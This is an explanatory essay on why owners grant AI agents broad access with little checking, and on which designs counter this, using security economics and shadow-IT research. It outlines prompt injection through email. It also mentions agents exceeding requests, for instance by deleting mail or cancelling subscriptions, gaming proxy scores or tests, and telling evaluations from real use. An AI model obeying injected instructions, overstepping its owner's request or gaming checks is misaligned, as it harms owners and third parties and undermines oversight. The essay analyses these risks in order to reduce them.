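# Why convenience drives the adoption of unsafe AI agents, and which designs counter it

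## What an unsafe AI agent is, and what counts as a safer option

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending email or making purchases. Programmers were the first large group to adopt agents, for writing and testing code. During 2026, agents for everyday errands reached the general public, including the open-source OpenClaw and Meta's Muse. An agent is useful largely because of what it can access. Its owner decides which accounts it can use, how much money it can spend and how often it has to stop and ask. People and firms often grant broad access and check little, even when a safer arrangement would do the same work. This is partly because of how much trouble the safer arrangement takes, and partly because of who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Both problems arose with passwords and bank cards long before agents existed.

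A chatbot answers questions and retrieves information, but leaves the user to act on it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to show how an agent differs. A chatbot helps draft the wording, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Both use a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. In an agent, other software gives the model a set of tools. The model writes a request to use one, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is complete.

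### How many people use agents

The best-documented users are software developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 annual survey that 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts the figure at 59% among a smaller group of about 1,100 people who were asked the same question in April 2026. Most of the growth came from daily users, whose share rose from 14% to 37%. The survey mostly let respondents decide what "agent" meant, but it had a separate "no" option for people who used only AI tools that are "not autonomous". A programmer whose software only suggests the next line of code therefore counted as a non-user.

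For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. It found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, compared with 50% weekly use in Stack Overflow's April survey. Fast growth between the surveys may account for some of the gap. The samples also differ, since Stack Overflow's included students, academics and executives, whereas JetBrains counted only people in coding and closely related jobs and weighted the answers to match the world's developers. JetBrains also defined use broadly, counting agents "in one form or another", on the developer's own machine or in the cloud.

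Stack Overflow's next annual survey does not extend the 31% and 59% series. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents, but that figure excludes respondents who don't use AI. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the main question now covers "AI tools or AI agents" together, and that frequent visitors to the site are overrepresented because respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels.

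Estimates of consumer adoption depend even more on what is counted. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week. Shopping through an agent appeared rarer still. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* cites surveys by the logistics company Radial in which 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it.

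### One task, and what an agent needs for it

Suppose someone asks an agent to sort the morning's email and pay the electricity bill, a job that takes a person perhaps fifteen minutes. To do it without help, the agent needs something different at each step.

| Step | Account or stored credential | Tool | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | Login for the mail account | Mail reader | None beyond reading |
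| Label, archive or delete them | The same login | Mailbox editor | To change the mailbox |
| Find the bill and the amount due | Possibly a login for the supplier's site | Document reader, web browser | None beyond reading |
| Pay | Bank login, or a saved card | Payment form or banking connection | To spend money |
| File the receipt and answer the supplier | Login for a file store and for mail | File writer, mail sender | To write in the owner's name |

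A credential here is anything that proves the right to enter an account, such as a password or a digital key that the mail service issues to the agent. Most steps need little access, but owners rarely grant it step by step. They connect the mail account once, and the connection may let the agent read, send and delete mail. Because other services send password-reset links to the mailbox, an agent with full access to it may also be able to enter the owner's other accounts, even though nobody meant to allow that.

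### How the task goes wrong

The agent may make a mistake. It might take last month's balance for the amount now due, pay a bill that a direct debit has already covered, or file a hospital letter under promotions. People make such errors too, but they usually have a moment to catch them. Roy Ka-Wei Lee writes in The Straits Times (*Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?*, 2026) that a person can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, whereas an assistant that misunderstands may spend money, send an email or disclose something private before its owner notices.

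An agent can also do what its owner asked and then take further actions that the owner didn't request. For example, an agent told to tidy the inbox might delete three years of newsletters and cancel the subscriptions. It might also switch the household to a cheaper electricity tariff when told only to pay the bill. The owner might have liked the tariff, but never asked for the switch. Developers regularly encounter this problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, who described stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

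Prompt injection is an outsider's attempt to divert an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. It can work because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of the inbox as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which words have the user's authority. Anyone can send an email. If a message contains instructions aimed at the agent, the model may follow them, and the sender can then use whatever the agent can reach, including the mailbox and the payment tool. Training can make a model harder to divert, but attacks can still succeed.

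Limiting what an agent can do limits the damage it can cause, whatever goes wrong. For example, an agent that has no way to make payments cannot pay the wrong firm, whether it misreads an invoice or obeys a stranger's email.

### The safer options and their price

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers went beyond reliability and asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Products already offer versions of all three, though the burden on the user varies a good deal.

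The most direct safer option is to narrow the agent's access. The owner lets the agent read and label mail but not send or delete it, and gives it a payment method that works for one supplier up to, say, $150 a month. Most of the work comes at the start, when someone has to determine what the task requires, find the right settings at the mail service and the bank, and repeat this for every account. Changes in circumstances create more work. If the household moves to a new electricity company, for example, the agent cannot pay it until someone updates the settings. This option is not available where a service offers only full access or none.

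A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Ortutay reports that, according to Meta, Muse has one, which keeps the agent and the user's data together on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and closed off from other systems. An agent confined this way cannot read the tax files on its owner's laptop, even when they would help, so the owner has to copy in whatever the task requires. A sandbox offers limited protection when the agent pays the electricity bill, because the owner must still connect the mailbox and the payment method, and the sandbox does not stop the agent from using that connection to make a wrong payment.

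A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action, such as paying $84 to a company, before the agent carries it out. It requires the user's presence and attention. If the agent reaches the payment while its owner is driving, it waits until the owner has parked. But Wu and colleagues note that an agent that continues on a wrong assumption can leave work to repair later. People favor prompts when asked about them in the abstract. In the Radial surveys that Chain Store Age reported, 53% of consumers would require approval before any purchase. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, cites a February 2026 poll of 1,500 US adults by the research firm Ipsos in which only 27% of the youngest adults, and 4% of those born between 1965 and 1980, would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval. However, the respondents had mostly never had to deal with such prompts, and attention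 tends to fall as prompts accumulate.

In automatic review, a separate model checks each proposed action, so the user doesn't have to, and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. Muse's reviewer is a second agent called Sentinel. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Sentinel helps keep Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Automatic review leaves the user with almost nothing to do, but it adds a short delay, and the extra computing costs money. The reviewer may also hold up a legitimate payment or let a bad one through.

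Undo lets the owner reverse an agent's actions after the fact. For example, the agent archives messages instead of deleting them, the mail service holds outgoing mail for a few minutes, or the shop accepts returns. The owner gives up some speed and finality and has to check the results while they can still be reversed. Undo also can't recall private information once a stranger has read it. Still, it appears to make people more willing to delegate. Retail Dive reports a survey by the marketing firm RTB House in which 42% of American millennials said they would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return a purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that safeguard. The difference is modest and the question was hypothetical, but the result suggests that a protection can make an agent more appealing.

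How much of this effort the user must make depends on the default, the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. Meta built Muse's virtual machine and reviewer into the product, so users don't have to set them up. Someone who installs an agent on a home computer may have to set up the same protections alone, and will have none of them until then.

### When a deployment is unsafe

An unsafe deployment is an agent run with more access or less checking than its task needs, when a workable safer setup exists. Model quality alone doesn't determine whether a deployment is safe, because the same model can sort the mail with a capped payment method and no permission to delete, or with the owner's main password and an unlimited card. A more capable model will misread fewer invoices and may resist hostile email better, so the task may need less checking. But when it does fail, it can do as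 much damage as a weaker model with the same access.

An action counts as checked only if a person or a program examines it, so a prompt that the user approves unread is not a check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for this, since a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished program. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentage may not hold for developers at large, but the contrast between the two habits is harder to dismiss because it appears within the same people.

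The phrase "than its task needs" is the loosest part of the definition, and it is hardest to apply to personal agents. Paying one bill is a clearly limited task, but "look after my finances" is so broad that an owner who sets it can justify almost any access. For tasks this broad, the amount of checking matters more, and so does whether the owner could have split the task into smaller ones.

"Workable" means that the safer setup can do the same job. Suppose the only alternative to an agent with full access is one that can sort mail but can't pay bills. Turning it down shows that a person wants the bill paid, not that they are willing to take risks. Comparing an agent with no agent has the same problem. In a fair comparison, both setups pay the bill, but the safer one takes ten more minutes to configure or requires a tap on the phone each month. If people who know about both still choose the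 less safe one, the extra ten minutes or the tap becomes a plausible explanation.

The difference between an inconvenience and a lost function can depend on how the agent is used. An approval prompt takes a few seconds for someone at a desk, but an agent meant to pay a bill overnight stops at the first prompt, and the bill is still unpaid in the morning. For that agent's owner, a prompt before every action is not a real alternative, but a payment method with a spending cap and a single payee might be.

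## Why people reject security that would benefit everyone

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible trade, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks do. Security specialists had previously blamed weak passwords and ignored browser warnings on users who were lazy or didn't understand the danger. The owner of an AI agent who skips the spending cap or the permission prompt makes the kind of trade Herley described, saving effort now and accepting a possible loss later.

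### Comparing the effort with the harm

Everyone who follows security advice spends effort on it, often every day, but it benefits only the people the attack would otherwise have hit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year each, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than a second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely.

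Most advice stops only some attacks, so it justifies less effort. Herley's condition is that the effort of following advice must be less than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. If the advice in the example prevented half the attacks, Δp would be 0.5%, and the advice would justify about half a second of effort a day.

Herley applied this test to phishing, in which criminals build a fake sign-in page to collect passwords. The standard advice was to read the web address before signing in. Using an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and again assuming that each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, he calculated that the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to it. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take about six hours a year, 164 times as much. He also put US phishing losses at $60 million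 a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online, which was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of the time.

Other advice failed the test because it prevented little harm. A long, complicated password doesn't help someone who types it into a phishing page or whose computer has a program that records keystrokes. Browsers also warned about faulty certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or didn't match the site's name. Each demand also used up some of people's limited patience, which researchers on workplace security call a compliance budget. The US government's cyber-emergency team alone offered 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

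Herley based these estimates on the number of victims at a time when some people were already being careful and mail systems were filtering out some phishing emails, so losses might have been higher if everyone had stopped being careful. He also admitted that nobody knew how many victims most attacks had. But phishing losses would have to be more than a hundred times his estimate before spending a minute a day on precautions became worthwhile.

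Herley calls the effort that users spend on security an "externality" because criminals cause that effort but don't bear it. More commonly, the word means harm that a choice does to people who didn't make it. *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, compares someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet with someone who burns a coal fire, since neither bears the full consequences of what they do. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, if an attacker takes over someone's email agent and sends malicious links to the whole address book, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in how the owner set up the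 agent.

### A rule for the user and a rule for society

Four quantities are enough to show when a user's interest and everyone's interest differ. The effort cost, *c*, is what the safer option costs the person choosing it, in time, delay and lost function. The probability of harm is *p* and its size is *L*, so the expected loss is *pL*. The private share, *s*, is the fraction of the loss that falls on the person choosing. If the safer option prevents the whole loss, then:

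- the user takes the safer option if *s* × *pL* is greater than *c*;
- society gains from it if *pL* is greater than *c*.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5,000 loss, so the expected loss is $50 a year. The owner would bear 20% of that, or $10. A safer setup would prevent the loss but cost the owner $30 a year in time and trouble, so the owner refuses it. Refusing leaves the owner $20 better off and everyone else $40 worse off, even though the safer setup would save society $50 for the same $30.

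The same conflict arises for any safer setup that costs between $10 and $50. Above $50, refusing is the right choice for society too, and most of Herley's examples are in that range. His figure of 33 cents per person covered all phishing losses, whether they fell on banks or on customers, and checking addresses still cost far more. Pressing people harder to follow that advice would have made little sense. But people who refuse a $30 setup that prevents a $50 loss are turning down something worth more than it costs.

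There are three ways to change the owner's decision: lower *c*, raise *s*, or make *p* visible to people who underestimate it.

| Situation | Owner expects to save | Cost to owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $30 | Refuses |
| The setup gets easier, and *c* falls to $8 | $10 | $8 | Accepts |
| The owner bears 70% of the loss | $35 | $30 | Accepts |
| The owner bears 70% but thinks *p* is 0.5% | $17.50 | $30 | Refuses |
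| The same owner learns that *p* is 1% | $35 | $30 | Accepts |

Lowering *c* works even if the owner doesn't know about the risk or care about other people, though someone has to pay for the easier design. Raising *s* gives the owner a reason to be careful but doesn't make it any easier. If the owner has no workable way to prevent the loss, raising *s* only changes who bears it. Making *p* visible helps in the fewest cases. At the starting values, an owner who knows the exact risk still refuses the security, and would accept it only if they believed *p* was above 3%. An owner who had overestimated the danger might become less careful after learning the true figure.

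The rule is a simplification. Few people do this calculation, and Herley claims only that users weigh costs and benefits implicitly. The rule also equates a 1% chance of losing $5,000 with a certain loss of $50, although someone with no savings might pay more than $50 to avoid the risk. If a safeguard prevents only some of the harm, the relevant figure is the reduction in *p*, as in Herley's condition.

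### When one firm's safety depends on another's

So far, *p* has depended only on what the owner does. Firms that exchange files, software or messages can also be harmed through each other. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied this problem in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also receives bags from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

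Suppose two firms have connected computer systems. Without protection, each has a 1% chance a year of a direct infection from outside, which would cost it $1,200. Protection costs $10 and stops direct infections, but it can't stop one that arrives from the partner. A partner without protection has a 30% chance a year of passing on an infection. This figure is deliberately high, and it is the overall chance, not the chance if the partner is infected. A second infection adds no damage.

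If its partner invests in protection, a firm can spend $10 to remove an expected loss of $12, so investing is worthwhile. If the partner doesn't invest, the firm has a 30% chance of suffering the loss even if it invests. Its own protection makes a difference only in the other 70% of cases, so it is worth 70% of $12, or $8.40, which is less than the $10 it costs. The table shows one firm's expected cost for the year, including the price of protection.

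| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | $10.00 | $370.00 |
| Firm does not invest | $12.00 | $368.40 |

If both firms invest, either would lose $2 by stopping, and if neither invests, a firm that started alone would lose $1.60. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no one can do better by changing course alone. Each firm's yearly costs are $358.40 higher when neither invests than when both do. That gap is so large because of the high chance of infection from the partner, but two stable outcomes can also arise when the chance is lower. In an example by Kunreuther and Heal, the chance of harm from the other party is 10% and protection costs $185. Protection is worth $200 if the partner is protected and $180 if not, so buying it makes financial sense only if the partner is protected too.

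This is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other side does. Here, a firm that expects its partner to invest wants to invest too, so a believable promise or a contract clause may be enough. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags, and that members could refuse bags from airlines that don't. A fine can also work, and in the two-firm example any fine above $1.60 makes investing worthwhile even when the partner doesn't invest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ from one another and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow.

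A firm has less incentive to protect itself as a computer network grows. With ten unprotected partners, each with a separate 30% chance of passing on an infection, protecting itself would save a firm only about 34 cents a year. Kunreuther and Heal found that this saving falls towards zero in a very large network where nobody else is protected. The saving doesn't fall to zero in the airline version, because a bomb explodes only once, whereas a virus can spread from one computer to all the others.

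Agents that deal with one another are more like the computer network. Suppose one firm's purchasing agent reads invoices and messages from a supplier's agent. An attacker who controls the supplier's agent can send hidden instructions from an address the buyer trusts. Protection in the two-firm example loses value because it stops only direct attacks. But a cap on the purchasing agent's payments also limits the loss from a trusted supplier's message, so the buyer has a reason to set one even if the supplier is careless.

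### Paying for security that buyers can't see

A buyer also has to be able to tell which product is safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens in a market where buyers can't judge quality, and Anderson applied the argument to computer security. Imagine 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the lemons remain on sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

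Anderson argued that security products have the same problem. If customers can't tell a strong product from a weak one, they won't pay more for the strong one, and its maker can't recover the cost of the extra work. A person choosing between two agents can compare their prices and see within a day which is easier to use, but it is much harder to find out how often each one follows an instruction hidden in an email.

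A vendor that knows how to build a safer product may still delay doing so. Anderson pointed out that software markets reward whoever attracts users and outside developers first, because each new user or developer makes a product more attractive to others. Strict security makes outside developers' work harder, so it can be rational for a vendor to release a product early with weak protection and strengthen it after winning the market.

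The usual remedy is to have someone else test the product, but how well this works depends largely on who pays the tester. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. The US government's earlier scheme, the Orange Book, avoided the problem because the government relied on the products and evaluated them itself.

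One objection to the comparison with used cars is that sellers of security know as little as their customers, as Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Vendors of AI agents may have the same problem. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer's own tests can miss dangerous behavior. Requiring vendors to publish safety figures would help a great deal if they knew how safe their agents were, but where they don't, someone has to measure it first.

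*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when they can buy certainty. In an online experiment, 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35 coins, with 50 coins equal to $1. To get the personalised basket, participants had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise the price they faced later by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In comparison groups, a lottery created the same financial risk without any leak.

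On average, the personalised basket was worth more money than the standard one at a 30% risk, and no less at 50%. When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half chose personalisation, whether the danger was a leak or a lottery. With the vague range, 56% chose it in the lottery group, compared with 42% when data on their preferences could leak and 34% when the data covered gender, age and income. So the threat of a leak put people off only when they didn't know how likely it was, and giving them a precise probability didn't make them more cautious.

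Participants could then bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round. Earlier field experiments had found that many shoppers wouldn't pay even a small premium for more privacy, but here the bids were high. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had declined it bid 13.6. The label's monetary value was at most 15 coins, the difference in value between the two baskets. The researchers had also expected people who chose personalisation to bid less than the others, since they had already accepted the risk.

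Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from earlier research. Their label was a perfect guarantee, the harm came soon, and its cost was easy to work out. The design may also have pushed bids towards the expected answer. Participants could bid from 0 to 30 coins, and someone unsure might settle on the midpoint of 15 anyway. Those 15 coins were worth only 30 cents. Bids were also about the same in the lottery groups, which suggests that people were mostly paying to avoid losing money, regardless of how they felt about privacy.

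Most importantly, participants bore the whole financial loss themselves, so *s* was 100%. The results are encouraging for trustworthy labels when the buyer bears the loss, but less so when most of the loss falls on someone else.

Experiencing a leak didn't put people off either. Participants who had suffered one in the first round were more likely to choose personalisation in the second. This is partly because only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could suffer a leak, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the leak from a liking for the product. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a bad experience alone to make people careful.

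### Whether markets make firms careful

Firms have more reason than individuals to work out the cost of an accident, and customers can punish a careless firm by leaving. Two economic models from late 2026 address how effective this pressure is. Both derive their results from assumptions, so they are most useful for showing what its effectiveness depends on.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the agency's reputation, but the supplier loses nothing. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. The supplier's spending improves the model for every agency, while an agency's spending improves only its own version.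 The supplier first decides how much to spend, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers.

In this model, the competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Each firm does this because fewer accidents lower its costs, which lets it win business from its rivals. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because it also shrinks profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from each improvement. The supplier may spend too little on safety, because its work saves money for all its customers but it gets back only part of that value in fees. The customers would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't reach that deal when each negotiates separately.

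Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces safety investment in the model, whether it applies to the supplier or the firms. If the standard is too strict, however, firms may decide not to use AI, or the supplier may leave the market.

A firm's incentive to invest in security depends largely on whether it bears the loss from accidents. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost firms money through damaged reputations or fines, which gives them a direct reason to prevent accidents. The main analysis leaves out harm to consumers that doesn't affect the firm, and the model doesn't cover catastrophic accidents. A travel agency would have much less reason to invest in security if its AI agent could leak customers' passport details without the agency losing customers or money.

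In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a firm that gives computing capacity to an agent whose goals differ from its owner's. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a "proxy score", which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent divides its capacity between useful work and raising the score.

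Price changes somewhat limit how much capacity the agents divert from useful work. If agents across the economy divert capacity, firms demand less labor and wages fall. Cheaper labor and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents also value profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

This restraint weakens if diversion can also cause a loss that hits all firms. Pinter cites a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as an example of agents harming outsiders. The risk of a loss to all firms lowers the expected reward from useful work but doesn't change the proxy score, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further. With one set of illustrative numbers, the model has three outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. The middle one is unstable because small errors in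 expectations move the economy away from it. As with the two connected firms, the same economy can end up in a good or bad state depending on what everyone expects.

Each owner treats the shared risk as beyond its control, so owners can install more AI capacity than is good for society. Pinter finds that more checking doesn't always solve the problem. If all firms check their agents more and keep the same capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the benefit disappears. A coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can do better. (In a version with two industries, there can instead be too little AI capacity in one of them, so a general tax on AI capacity wouldn't necessarily help.)

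Pinter asked several leading AI systems to suggest realistic values for the model's parameters. With their central estimates, the model had a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence about the real economy, because nobody has measured how much agents value a proxy score.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a similar concern about checking agents' work in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Having an agent do a task keeps getting cheaper, but a person still needs time to check the result. As agents do more work, a firm can gain by using unchecked results while others bear part of the risk. In the choice rule, *c* for human checking grows with the number of tasks. Using another AI system as the checker would lower *c*, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same mistakes.

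### Does Herley's argument apply to agents?

Herley's conclusion depended on losses being small on average and mostly refunded by banks. Neither condition may hold for agents with broad access. An agent may reach several accounts at once, whereas a stolen password often opens one. A bank may refund a transfer made by a thief, but it is less clear that it will refund a payment that the owner's own agent sent to the wrong company with valid credentials. Neither a refund nor an undo feature can recall private information once it has been shared.

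Larger losses justify more effort, but how much more depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents. If Herley's 1% chance of harm stays the same but a victim loses 200 hours instead of 10, perhaps rebuilding records and recovering accounts, the expected loss is two hours a year, or about 20 seconds a day. Taking half an hour a year to cap an agent's spending and remove its permission to delete mail is then worthwhile even if it prevents only a third of the harm. With a 10-hour loss, the same half hour would be a waste, because the expected loss would be only six minutes a year.

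Permission prompts are much harder to justify this way. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and each request takes three seconds to read, the owner spends about 15 hours a year reading them. At a 1% chance of harm, the prompts would be worth the time only if they prevented every loss and a victim would otherwise lose roughly 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. These figures are invented, but they show why an owner might sensibly accept half an hour of setup but refuse to read every prompt.

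Learning the risk from experience is also harder for owners. Herley thought that users often understood the danger better than experts did, because they had ignored the advice for years and little had happened. Experience is a less reliable guide when harm is rare and severe. If one owner in 1,000 loses $100,000 each year, the average loss is $100, but the other 999 lose nothing and may conclude that their setup is safe. The risk can also change quickly, since an attack that works on one copy of a popular agent may work on many others. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, so experts can't easily estimate the risk either.

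That uncertainty doesn't justify planning for the worst case everywhere. Herley criticised security experts for describing the worst that could happen to a victim when the average user would suffer far less, and it is easy to make the same mistake with agents. Many of the errors agents make will do little harm, such as misfiling a newsletter or making a duplicate payment that the supplier returns. Someone whose agent can only read and label mostly unimportant mail may be right to ignore most security advice. More effort is much easier to justify when an agent can spend money, delete the only copy of a file, or send private information to strangers.

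## Employees who use unapproved software and AI

An employee who follows a security rule spends time that their manager wants them to spend on other work. If they ignore the rule and customer data leaks, the employer and its customers usually bear most of the loss. Staff have long found ways around employers' policies, website blocks and disciplinary measures. Software that people use for work without their employer's approval is called shadow IT, or shadow AI if it is an AI tool. AI agents can enter a workplace the same way, since an employee may be able to connect one to a work mailbox without asking anybody.

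### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on those they perceived for the organisation. People accept some effort for their employer's sake, but they comply less once it exceeds a limit, which the researchers called the compliance budget. They argued that a firm should manage this budget as it manages money, and use it for the rules that matter most.

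Herley assesses each piece of security advice separately, but if employees have a limited budget of effort for security, each rule also competes with the others. Suppose a sales assistant will put up with ten minutes of security a day. Signing in to various systems takes four minutes, and sending customer files through an encrypted service takes five. The firm then asks staff to fill in a two-minute form each time they use an AI tool, which the assistant does three times a day, bringing the total to 15 minutes. The assistant might keep filling in the form, because a manager checks it, and go back to sending customer files by ordinary email, because nobody checks that. The form might have been worth six minutes a day on its own, but here it has displaced a more useful rule.

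Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is, or whether people stop complying suddenly or gradually. Beautement and colleagues thought that organisations could shift the limit by changing how employees see the burdens and benefits of complying.

### Staff who build their own security

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with US- and UK-based employees of one multinational, who worked in areas such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies and didn't press anyone to admit to breaking them.

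All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, but many still broke the rules. The usual explanation for rule-breaking, that staff don't care or don't understand, therefore fitted them poorly. *Comply or die is dead*, a related analysis of 126 employees, had sorted the reasons into three groups: people didn't know about the risk or the rule, following the rule took too much effort, or following it was impossible. Kirlappos and colleagues found that security-conscious employees who couldn't work with the official protections often made their own, which the researchers called "shadow security".

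For example, the policy required encrypted memory sticks, but an employee who didn't have one copied files onto an ordinary stick, moved them to the other computer and then deleted them from the stick. The employee admitted that this "isn't perfect" but found it quicker and easier than following the policy. Deleting the files was meant to protect them, but it may not have worked, because an attacker can often recover deleted files.

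Thirteen participants described people using a colleague's login because the company took so long to grant access. One new team member used other people's accounts for about four months while he waited for his own, which arrived when he was about to leave. Shared logins make it hard to tell later who did what.

Another problem was a filter that stopped documents arriving from outside the company. One employee said the first trick a colleague taught them was to have the sender change the file's extension so it would get through. In all, 43 people described using unofficial methods when security blocked their work. One carried two company laptops, an unlocked one for installing technical software and a locked one for everyday tasks.

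Line managers decided who could see which data and advised their teams on what was safe, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Like their staff, they put productivity first and tolerated workarounds that protected it. Eight participants said that complaints to the security department seemed to have no effect. One had reported that a contractor's laptop still held a director's information.

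Kirlappos and colleagues recommended that organisations learn from these workarounds instead of trying to stamp them out. They made four proposals:

- reduce the effort that compliance takes;
- involve staff in designing security;
- measure how a new rule affects people's work after introducing it;
- train managers to give security advice.

The third proposal matters because a lack of complaints may only mean that everyone has found a way around the rule. The researchers also warned that a technical barrier may prevent workarounds but leave staff resentful if the original problem remains.

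The interviews are good evidence of how people reason, but weak evidence of how common each workaround was. The researchers scheduled interviews with the first 120 people who answered a call for volunteers in the company newsletter, and participants may have shared logins without mentioning it. A doctoral thesis with the same main title (Kirlappos, 2016) extended the research to a second large organisation, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in total. It gives the same basic account, in which employees adapt or replace official security when it reduces their productivity too much.

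### How many employees use unapproved AI

Recent survey estimates of how many employees use unapproved AI, or "shadow AI", vary widely. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) reports that 27% of employees have used unapproved AI applications, while the security company BlackFog (2026) reports 49%. Janke's *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (2026) cites 66% from a survey commissioned by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical incidents. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives a range of one-fifth to one-third from a survey commissioned by the computer maker Lenovo.

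| Survey | Who answered | What it counted, in the sponsor's or reporter's words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, including 1,901 IT and security staff | Use of AI applications "not purchased or approved by their company" | 27% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US firms with more than 500 staff, November 2025 | Use of AI tools "not sanctioned by their employer" | 49% |
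| Lenovo, reported by Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, 12 countries, December 2025 to January 2026 | AI use "outside the influence and governance of the IT function" | One-fifth to one-third |
| PagerDuty, reported by Janke | 1,250 office staff outside IT and technology, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, four countries, April 2026 | Use of AI at work by people "believing they were not permitted" to | 66% |

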